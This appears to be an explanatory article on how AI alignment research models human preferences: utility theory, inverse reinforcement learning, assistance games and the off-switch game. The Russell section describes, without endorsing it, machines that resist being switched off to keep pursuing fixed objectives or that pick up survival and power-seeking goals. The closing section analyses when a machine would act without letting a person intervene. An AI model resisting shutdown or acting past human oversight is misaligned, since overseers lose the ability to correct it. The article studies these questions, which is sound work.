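# Formal models of human preferences in value alignment and the case that they oversimplify

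## Preferences, utility functions and why machines are asked to infer them

Value alignment is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Because "values" is a vague term, many researchers instead use preferences, as economics and decision theory define them, which they can calculate with. A machine built this way treats what a person wants as an unknown quantity, estimates it from the person's observed choices, comparisons and requests, and acts on the estimate.

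In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the practice of representing human values as an ordering of options the preferentist approach. They consider it dominant in both the theory and the practice of alignment, but think it oversimplifies because human values are too varied and too rich in meaning for such an ordering to capture. The methods they have in mind include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a scoring rule to people's comparisons of a model's outputs and trains the model to score well. Both methods borrow their basic concepts from older disciplines. The dispute is hard to follow without those concepts, partly because people on either side do not always mean the same thing by "preference".

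### Three meanings of "preference"

A preference ranks one option above another, such as coffee above tea. Disciplines disagree about what more it involves, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), nobody has yet produced a single account that suits all of them. Some writers mean a tendency to choose, so a person who prefers coffee will usually take it when offered both drinks. Others, especially psychologists, mean a liking, so she gets more pleasure from coffee than from tea. Still others mean her overall judgement that coffee is better, after weighing everything that matters to her.

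What people tend to choose, what they like and what they judge best usually agree when the options are coffee and tea, but they can differ. Suppose a nurse comes home from a late shift with an hour to herself. Most nights she watches short videos, though she knows from experience that she would enjoy a novel more. If a friend asked her what the best use of the hour would be, she would say that she ought to ring her brother, who has been ill. A machine built to give her what she prefers would favour the videos if its designers meant what she tends to choose, the novel if they meant what she likes most, and the call if they meant what she judges best.

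Much of economics treats preference as a tendency to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a kind of judgement.

### What choices reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the classic account of preferences as choices in 1938. He wanted a theory of consumers that made no claims about pleasure or anything else in the mind, so he started from purchases. Suppose that loaves and apples cost £1 each, and that a shopper with £10 buys six loaves and four apples. She could have bought four loaves and five apples for £9, so in Samuelson's terms she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. His theory required only that her choices be consistent. In later weeks, whatever the prices, she should buy the second basket only when she can't afford the first.

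A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who did most to bring this way of thinking into AI safety, gave an everyday example on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). If someone chooses a ham and cheese pizza over a bubblegum and pineapple one, an economist infers that she prefers ham and cheese, which seems reasonable.

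The method's great advantage is that the observer needs no access to anyone's mind. But an economist who watched the nurse for a month would conclude that she prefers videos to her brother. Russell treats a choice as evidence of a preference, but evidence that can mislead. In the same conversation he pointed out that people suffer from weakness of will, doing one thing while knowing another is right, and that they lose their temper and regret it afterwards.

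### Putting numbers on preferences

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When every outcome is certain, the numbers represent only the order of preference. If someone prefers a week in the mountains to a week by the sea, and a week by the sea to a week at home, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences as well as 1,000, 2 and 1 do.

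Choices under risk reveal more. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each. (A certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1.) They laid down conditions on such preferences, which modern textbooks usually present as four axioms. For the holidaymaker they come to this:

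- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. She never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if she prefers the mountains to the sea and the sea to home, she prefers the mountains to home.
- Continuity: there is some probability at which a gamble between the mountains and home is exactly as good to her as the sea for certain. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability.
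- Independence: if she prefers the sea to home, she also prefers "heads the sea, tails a week's work" to "heads home, tails a week's work". What happens on tails is the same either way, so it should not affect her choice.

A well-known practical defence of transitivity is that a person who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up back where she started, but poorer. Completeness is the most contested of the four axioms. It looks plausible if preferences are choices, since a person who has to choose will always choose something, but less so if they are judgements, since she may well judge neither of two careers to be better.

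The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem also provides a way to find the utilities. With the mountains set at 1 and home at 0, the holidaymaker is asked what chance of the mountains, with home as the alternative, would make her indifferent between the gamble and the sea. If she answers 70 per cent, the sea has a utility of 0.7. Her other choices follow from these utilities. She prefers the sea to an even gamble between the mountains and home, which has an expected utility of 0.5, but she prefers an 80 per cent chance of the mountains, with an expected utility of 0.8, to the sea.

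The zero and the unit are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by 50 and adding 100 gives the sea 135, the even gamble 125 and the better gamble 140, and leaves every choice the same. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless on this scale. The theorem also gives no way to compare one person's 0.7 with another's, which matters whenever a machine has to serve two people at once.

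A utility function represents a person's preferences but not the reasons for them. The holidaymaker's utility of 0.7 for the sea is derived from how she ranks gambles, so it doesn't explain why she prefers the sea to an even gamble. She might prefer it because her knees are bad or because she grew up on a coast, and the number would be the same. Whether a machine can do without the reasons is one of the points on which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree with the mainstream.

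### Acting step by step

Choosing a holiday is a single decision, but most behaviour is a sequence of steps, each of which changes what is possible next. AI researchers model such sequences with the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states, the actions available in them, the probabilities of what follows each action, a reward function, and a discount factor.

A commuter's bicycle, for example, is in one of two states, good or worn. When it is good, she rides it to work for a reward of 3 that day, and it has a 1 in 10 chance of being worn the next morning. When it is worn, she has two actions. She can ride it as it is, for a reward of 1, and it stays worn. Or she can spend the day and some money having it repaired, for a reward of −4, and start the next day with a good bicycle. The word "Markov" refers to the model's assumption that what happens next depends only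 on the present state and action, not on the bicycle's earlier history.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Two are worth comparing here, "always ride" and "repair when worn". The model compares them by adding up the rewards each is expected to bring, counting later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t days from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 today if it arrives tomorrow, and for 0.81 if it arrives the day after.

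Suppose the bicycle is worn this morning. "Always ride" brings 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. For "repair when worn", write V(good) and V(worn) for the discounted sums she can expect from each state. Then

V(worn) = −4 + γ × V(good)

V(good) = 3 + γ × (0.9 × V(good) + 0.1 × V(worn))

With γ = 0.9, V(worn) is about 17.8, and she should have the bicycle repaired. If she is more impatient, with γ = 0.5, "always ride" is worth 2 and the repair policy about −1.3, so she should keep riding the worn bicycle. Only γ differs between the two cases. An observer who saw her ride past the repair shop could not tell from that alone whether she places little value on a smooth ride or heavily discounts the future.

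The example also shows how reward differs from utility, although people often use the words interchangeably. A reward is assigned to a single step, while utility, as used in the previous section, is assigned to a whole outcome. In an MDP, the outcome is the entire course of events, and its utility is the discounted sum of its rewards. The repair day has the worst reward in the model, −4, but it is part of the best plan for the patient commuter, so treating that reward as a measure of what she prefers would be a mistake. The source of the reward function also depends on the method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a policy by trial and error, its designers supply the function, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning, researchers attribute one to a person.

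### Why Russell rejects fixed objectives

AI researchers have normally given machines their objectives since the field began. Russell calls this the standard model, in which people write down a goal, a cost function or a reward function, and the machine finds the actions that serve it best. Control theory, statistics and much of economics work the same way. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) acknowledges the model's achievements but calls it a mistake, because people have very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board.

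He likes to illustrate the point with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for, so his food and family turned to gold too. In an interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper (2019), *AI could be a disaster for humanity*, he added modern examples. If a machine were told to bring carbon dioxide back to historical levels, the easiest method might be to remove the people who produce it. A machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give the disease to millions of people to run trials in parallel.

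Piper asked Russell why we don't write down everything we don't mean. He replied that people have been drafting tax law for 6,000 years and taxpayers still find ways around it. A list of prohibitions blocks only the loopholes its drafters thought of, and a more capable optimiser will find others. Anything a reward function omits also has a weight of zero, so a car rewarded only for saving time will accept any risk to pedestrians to save a few seconds. If designers add pedestrian safety, they must decide how much it counts against time saved, and the same goes for every other item. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarises Russell's position, nobody can include and correctly weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats, or even know what the right ones are. A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist correction,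 because it can't achieve the objective if somebody switches it off.

These examples are thought experiments, but Russell also gives a real one: social media, where companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks. He told the Future of Life Institute that the algorithms had apparently learned to shift users' preferences towards extremes, where people click more predictably. This is an inference about what such an objective rewards, and only empirical evidence can show how far the platforms have changed anyone's politics.

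Some critics of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, found its disaster scenarios hard to believe. They argued that a machine clever enough to re-engineer the climate would have the common sense to see that nobody wanted to die for it. Perhaps it would, but the standard model defines intelligence as success at the given objective, so a machine could predict people's horror without giving that prediction any weight in what it maximises.

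### The three principles

*Human Compatible* sets out three principles in place of the standard model. Russell addresses them to the people who design machines and does not mean them as lines of code. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

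Under these principles, a machine treats a request as evidence of what a person prefers, not as an order to pursue at all costs. Someone who asks for coffee would, on the whole, rather have it than not, but she would not want the robot to empty her bank account for it. If she asks at a desert petrol station that has none, 250 miles from the nearest town, it makes sense for the robot to offer her tea. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to check with her, but an uncertain one can gain by asking first and by letting her switch it off. Russell and his colleagues formalised this as the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's reward function but only the person knows it.

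*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), presented at a conference, stated the principles in terms of human "values". The slides for a later talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), used "preferences" instead. That word is more precise, but it invites the objection that a preference for ham and cheese is a poor model for a commitment to justice.

Russell answers this by defining preferences broadly. In *If We Succeed* he defines human objectives as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures", which applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework to the whole future rather than to something like a week's holiday. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences*, a reader's summary of the book, explains the idea as a choice between films of the different lives a person might lead. A complete future includes what happens to everybody in it, so a father's wish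 that his children do well after his death counts as a preference, as does a stranger's concern for people she will never meet. Malice also counts, and the 2019 slides propose giving sadism, pride and envy no weight.

Nobody has ever chosen between two complete futures, so no one can observe these preferences directly in Samuelson's manner. People may not even know their own preferences. Russell has never tasted durian, a fruit that some love and others find disgusting, and says he is uncertain whether he would like it. His idea of a preference is therefore closer to the nurse's judgement about her evening than to her habit of watching videos, which is one clue among many. *If We Succeed* defines behaviour broadly enough to include commands, permissions, inaction, and even artefacts and social structures, all of which can serve as clues.

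AI has changed since Russell wrote the book. In the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he says the field shifted around 2020 from designing rational agents to training systems that imitate people, and that these systems may pick up human objectives such as staying alive and gaining power. A machine that imitates a coffee drinker acquires the goal of drinking coffee itself, but under the first principle, its goal should be for the person to get her coffee. Russell also still makes his older argument, and he invokes King Midas again in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

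Russell's 2019 slides describe people as irrational, inconsistent, sometimes nasty and limited in computing power. In his account, people are also moved by emotions that reveal what they want, and their preferences can change over time. To infer from a person's behavior how they rank whole futures, a machine needs a theory of how often that person errs, whether their preferences are stable, and whether those preferences fit on a single scale. What do designers assume about people when they treat human preferences as an unknown variable, and how much of it is true?

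## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) began with the simplest assumption designers can make about people, that they always act in the way that serves them best. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with a policy and searching for a reward function that would explain it. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

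### The problem and its assumptions

The observer in an IRL problem knows every part of a person's Markov decision process except the reward function and, in some versions, the discount factor. The observer also knows the person's policy or, more often, has a sample of her behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that nobody has a list of what a driver would do in every situation, but there are datasets of the paths that real cars took.

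To infer a person's reward function from her behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is a rule connecting her reward function with the policy she follows. Ng and Russell assumed that her policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would bring her a larger discounted sum of rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms now assume either this or a noisy version of it, in which people favour better actions but sometimes take worse ones. Most researchers also assume that a person's preferences fit a reward function and that her surroundings behave like an MDP.

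Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a machine can't drive on a motorway by simply copying people instead of inferring a reward function, because the pattern of traffic is different every time. In one of their experiments, an expert moved around a grid of 16,384 squares. Their copying algorithm repeated the expert's move where it had a record of one and moved at random elsewhere. A reward function also covers the squares the expert never visited. Abbeel and Ng say reinforcement learning is founded on the premise that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

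Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards from behaviour both to model how people and animals learn and to supply machines with reward functions, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Skalse and Abate observe that if the aim is a machine that drives well, the inferred rewards don't have to match the driver's real motives. Accuracy about motives matters a great deal, though, when the aim is to find out what somebody wants, as Russell's programme requires.

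### One walk past a café

A woman leaves home for a coffee. Her first step takes her either into the near café, where the reward is 1, or past it towards another café two steps further on, where the reward is r. There are no other rewards, the outing ends when she enters a café, and her discount factor is 0.9. She walks past the near café.

Seen from home, the near café is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the far one is worth 0.9³ × r = 0.729r. If she acts optimally and isn't indifferent between them, r must exceed 0.9/0.729, or about 1.23. She would take the same route for any r above that threshold, so her walk doesn't show whether she finds the far café slightly better or a hundred times better.

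Even this conclusion depends on the observer knowing that the near café has a reward of 1. If that reward is also unknown, say n, the observer can infer from the walk only that r is at least 1.23n. Setting both rewards to zero satisfies that condition. In fact, a reward function of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same amount and so every policy is optimal. A reward of −1 at both cafés also fits her walk, provided that she has to enter one of them, because an unpleasant coffee counts for less if she puts it off.

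### Four ways to choose among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell worked out the general condition for a finite MDP in which rewards depend only on the state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for the action the person takes, Pₐ the table for some other action, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards. Her policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, exactly when every other action a satisfies

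(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of discounted sums she can expect from each state if she keeps to her policy, like V(good) and V(worn) for the bicycle. The condition therefore requires her action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it in a few lines. The reward of the present state drops out, since she gets it whatever she does next. On the café street, one step leads either to a state worth n or to a state worth 0.81r, so the condition is that 0.81r ≥ n.

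Many reward functions meet this condition, so Ng and Russell chose the one that gives the largest total margin, summed across states, between the person's action and the next best one. They limited the size of each reward, because the margin could otherwise grow without limit. They also subtracted from the margin a penalty for the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which pushes most of the rewards to zero.

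Suppose that the rewards at the far café (r) and the near one (n) can range from −10 to 10. The margin is 0.729r − 0.9n, and without a penalty the rule sets r at 10 and n at −10. From one walk, the observer concludes that she loathes a café she in fact quite likes. A penalty of 0.85 per unit of reward changes the answer to 0 for the far café and −10 for the near one, and a penalty of 1.1 makes both zero. She took the same walk in all three cases, so the answers differ only because of the penalty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also recounts a 2010 criticism that margin methods require a demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, although many real choices are close.

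Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right reward function and aimed for the right performance. They described each state by a list of features, such as whether a car has just hit another or is driving in the middle lane, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it can be expected to accumulate. Multiplying these totals by the weights and adding them up gives the policy's value. If a machine's totals match the person's, it will therefore do as well as she does whatever the true weights are. The algorithm runs as follows:

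1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, within a size limit, under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

For the café street, the two features are being in the near café and being in the far café. The woman's totals are 0 and 0.729. If the algorithm starts with a policy of stopping at the near café, which has totals of 0.9 and 0, step 2 produces weights of about −0.78 for the near café and 0.63 for the far one. The optimal policy for these weights is to walk to the far café, which matches her totals exactly, so the algorithm stops. The machine now takes the same route as the woman, but its weight for the near café has the wrong sign.

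Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but they prove that it can produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that unknown function. The number of demonstrations their proof requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But designers have to choose the features, and if these leave out part of the true reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to what is missing. In a footnote, they suggest that the true reward function for driving may be "personal happiness", which is hard to write as a function of the states.

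Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian version in 2007, which considers many candidate reward functions at once. The observer gives each candidate a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour under that candidate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose r is 1, 2 or 4, all three are equally probable at first, and a model of noisy choice gives the woman a 40, 75 or 98 per cent chance, respectively, of passing the near café. The probabilities become about 19, 35 and 46 per cent after she passes it once, and about 10, 33 and 57 per cent after she passes it again. A machine that must act in the meantime can use the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, because the optimal policy for that average reward function is also the policy with the best expected result.

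If the observer assumed that the woman always chose optimally, it would predict with certainty that she would pass the near café whether r was 2 or 4. The first walk would rule out r = 1, but 2 and 4 would remain at 50 per cent each however often she repeated it. Under the noisy model, how often she lapses is evidence of how much the choice matters to her, so the observer would learn less from someone who never lapsed.

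In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed a problem with Abbeel and Ng's method that Oh sums up as "too many solutions". Suppose a man has three routes to work, with 0, 10 and 20 minutes in a park, and averages 15 minutes in the park. He might alternate between the two park routes, or he might take the longest one three days in four and avoid the park on the fourth. Ziebart's rule chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the 15-minute average allows. The three routes then have probabilities of 11.6, 26.8 and 61.6 per cent, so every extra ten minutes of park makes a route about 2.3 times as likely.

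When chance plays no part in the outcome, the maximum-entropy rule makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If ten minutes of park make a route 2.3 times as likely to be chosen, they are therefore worth the logarithm of 2.3, or about 0.83, in reward. The method produces both a reward function and a model of noisy behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles environments that involve chance. Skalse and Abate think this version may be a plausible picture of people with limited ability to plan. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train although a route with changes would be slightly faster if she caught every connection.

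### What stays ambiguous in the same environment

Even if the observer is right that a person acts optimally, several reward functions will fit her behaviour. Some differences between them are harmless. For example, doubling every reward on the café street is like changing the unit of a utility function, and doesn't change how the routes rank.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It pays a person a bonus for reaching some state and takes it back, with interest, when she moves on. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999. A function Φ gives each state a number, and the new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

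R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 1 for the stretch of street just beyond the near café and 0 everywhere else. The woman gets a bonus of 0.9 as she sets off past the near café and a penalty of 1 on the next step. Because the penalty comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping does not change the optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities are.

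Skalse and Abate add a third change, which they call S′-redistribution. An action can lead to several next states, and only the average reward over them affects what a person should do. Suppose that the far café has a free table nine times in ten, and that the woman stays either way. A reward function that gives her 2 with or without a table has the same average as one that gives her 2.2 with a table and 0.2 without one, so both predict the same walk.

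Skalse and Abate show that if a person's choices follow either of the two standard noisy models, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. An observer with unlimited data could then work out how she ranks every possible policy in that environment. If she is perfectly optimal, the observer can learn which policies are best but, except in trivial or special cases, not how she ranks the rest. In the café example, going to the far café is best whether r is 1.3 or 130, but tossing a coin between the two cafés is nearly as good when r is 1.3 and about half as good when r is 130.

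Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed and extended these findings for maximum-entropy behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit an observed policy. Whatever value the observer assigns to each state at each moment, exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour alone identifies rewards for states and actions only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for very general state and action spaces, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards for events that never happen.

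An observer can narrow the set of reward functions that could explain someone's behaviour by making further assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that if rewards depend only on the state, behaviour can identify them up to an added constant, provided that the transition probabilities meet a certain condition. But this assumption about rewards excludes people who also care how they reached a state, unless the state records that history.

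### Using the reward somewhere else

Reward functions that predict the same behaviour on the observed street can lead to different recommendations when the street changes. Suppose the far café becomes popular and is full nine times in ten. If the woman doesn't care about tables, the café's average reward is still 2 and it is worth 1.46 from home, so a machine should send her there. If her rewards are 2.2 with a table and 0.2 without, the average falls to 0.4 and the far café is worth only 0.29 from home, so the machine should send her to the near café, which is worth 0.9. Her earlier walks fit both sets of rewards equally well, so the machine can't use them to choose between the two recommendations.

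Shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. Suppose r is 2 and the machine uses the woman's reward function to advise a friend who has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5. For him the near café is worth 0.5 and the far one 0.25, so he should stop at the near one. Under the shaped version, he would get the bonus of 0.9 at once, while the later penalty of 1 would count for only 0.5. That adds 0.4 to the far café, raising its value to 0.65, so the machine would recommend it instead.

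Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are possible under every standard behavioural model. If the transition probabilities in the new environment differ in even one state, observing the person in the old environment cannot guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policies. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided the person's actions affect what happens next. They also show that two reward functions that fit the observed behaviour can always be as far apart as possible in the new environment, at a distance of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

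A tiny change can do so much damage because there is no limit to how much reward can be redistributed between outcomes. For example, a reward of −99 with a free table and 911 without one also averages 2 when the café is full one time in ten. If the chance of finding it full rises from 10 to 11 per cent, the average rises to about 12.

Nobody has rewards like that, and a sensible prior would exclude them. The theorems concern the worst case among all the reward functions that fit the behaviour, so they don't show how often a well-chosen prior would mislead a machine. They do undermine the premise that a learned reward function is transferable simply because it is a reward function. The inference has to rely partly on what designers already believe about people, for instance that they like to sit down, and the observed behaviour cannot test those beliefs.

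Observing her in other environments can check some of it. If the far café moves one step further away and the woman still walks to it, r is above 1.37. If it moves another step and she stops at the near café, r is below 1.52. Her choices on days when the far café is usually full would show whether she cares about tables. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied an observer who can choose the environments, and separated the ambiguity that such experiments remove from the ambiguity that no experiment can, such as the choice of unit. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments also reduces the ambiguity for maximum-entropy behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof from 2022 that a learned reward will transfer, even if the observer never fully identifies it, when the environments' transition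 probabilities are linearly independent. Roughly, this means that no environment's transition probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

Other people are also part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers two players, one of whom responds to the other, and an observer who wants to predict the responses. If the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies, the accuracy of the predictions is limited, whichever policy the first player follows. An experimenter can avoid this limit by having the first player vary her behaviour, but a machine that learns from ordinary life has to wait for people's circumstances to change.

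## Assistance games, in which the machine does not know the goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person who acts as if she were alone, so she never does anything just to teach the machine. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) replaced this arrangement with a game in which the person and the machine work together. They called the game CIRL, but most researchers now call it an assistance game.

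One of their examples is a woman who makes coffee in front of a robot. If she makes it efficiently, the robot never finds out where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the heat too long. If she wants the robot to make the coffee tomorrow, she should slow down and explain, and the robot should ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL doesn't account for her explanation or the robot's question, because it assumes that she cares only about getting today's coffee made.

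### The parts of the game

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, one of whom knows something the other doesn't. Each player has a set of actions, and what happens next depends on what both of them do. The game also has:

- a set of possible values for a reward parameter, θ (theta), which only the person observes
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and gives both players the same reward
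- a prior, known to both players, which assigns a probability to each starting state and value of θ.

θ can stand for anything that distinguishes one goal from another, such as the plan of a house or the relative value of tea and coffee. At the start, chance picks a state and a θ according to the prior, and the person learns what θ is. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did.

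A joint policy is a pair of policies, one for each player. Both players' actions can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the person's can also depend on θ. The best joint policy has the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the prior. Because the players share a reward, under this policy the person teaches and the machine asks questions whenever doing so increases this expected sum, without a separate rule telling them to.

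If the person ignores the machine, the game reduces to IRL. The machine's best response is then to infer θ from her behaviour and act on its average estimate. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues proposed a model closer to the assistance game than IRL is, but they treated the person as part of the machine's environment, so their model could not represent her reasons for teaching the machine.

Economists have long studied a similar situation, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs pay so that an employee will work for the firm's profit. The employee has her own desires, and would still have them if she knew exactly what the employer wanted. The machine in an assistance game has no interests of its own, and only its ignorance of θ can set it at odds with the person. The game assumes that engineers will build the machine this way. If systems trained to imitate people pick up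 human objectives, as Russell fears, the assumption is false for them and the game's results don't apply.

### Reducing two players to one planner

The players seem to face an endless regress. The machine has to interpret what the person does, the person has to predict that interpretation, the machine has to allow for that prediction, and so on. When two cooperating players each have private information, the time needed to find their best joint policy can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

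Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which the person learns at the outset. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a list of instructions, one for each possible θ. The person follows the instruction for her own θ. The coordinator can then rule out any θ whose instruction doesn't match what she did.

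The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. Here the hidden part is θ. With 100 states of the world and 20 possible goals, there are 2,000 combinations, however long the game lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best policy in this one-player problem achieves as much reward as the best joint policy in the original game. The players can therefore do as well as possible by basing their actions only on the current state, the machine's current probabilities for θ and, in the person's case, θ itself. They don't need to remember how the machine arrived at those probabilities.

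The reduced problem can still be very large. If the person has five possible actions and there are 20 possible goals, there are about 95 trillion possible lists of instructions. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on a joint policy before they start, though its inventors concede that nobody can program a person to follow one.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to show why a person might not do what is best for her in the short run. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine is not told θ and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

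If she were alone, she would choose between two paperclips, worth 2θ, two staples, worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each, worth 1. Two paperclips are best if θ is above 0.5, and two staples are best if it is below. One of each is never better than both of the other options, and it ties with them only if θ is exactly 0.5.

Suppose the machine expects her to choose in this way. If she makes two paperclips, it infers that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Making 90 paperclips is then worth 67.5 on average and making 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning, it answers two staples with 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. She can therefore expect the following:

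| She makes | Worth | The machine makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |

One of each is best for her when 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. By giving up 0.02, she gets the machine to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

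The machine's replies remain the best ones once it learns to expect this from her, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Averaged over all values of θ, her teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27. The total would be about 69.28 if the machine knew θ from the start, so her teaching recovers nearly all of the loss from the machine's ignorance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then continues alone from a random square. A simulated expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher visited other good areas too. Across 500 reward functions, the robot did better after teaching on every measure. It learned most when it assumed that the person was moderately reliable, because too many reward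 functions would lead a perfectly reliable person to take the same route. No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach in this way.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, uses an assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has three options. It can act at once, without letting the person intervene. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

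Suppose a machine that manages a small shop's stock is considering a large order of umbrellas. As far as the machine knows, the order is equally likely to be worth +40 or −30 to the owner, but she can tell which. If the machine places the order at once, the expected value is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 5. If it proposes the order and waits, she allows a good order and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20.

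Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad. Deferring helps because her decision depends on the value of the order. A power cut that stopped the machine half the time, whether the order was good or bad, would only reduce the expected value from 5 to 2.5.

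Real shop owners make mistakes. If this one misjudges the order with probability p, whether it is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.5 × 40 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × 30 × p = 20 − 35p

This is more than 5 only if p is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The threshold falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident that the order is good. At 90 per cent confidence, acting at once is worth 33 and deferring is worth 36 − 39p, so the machine should defer only if she errs less than about 8 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the order is good, it should defer only if she never errs.

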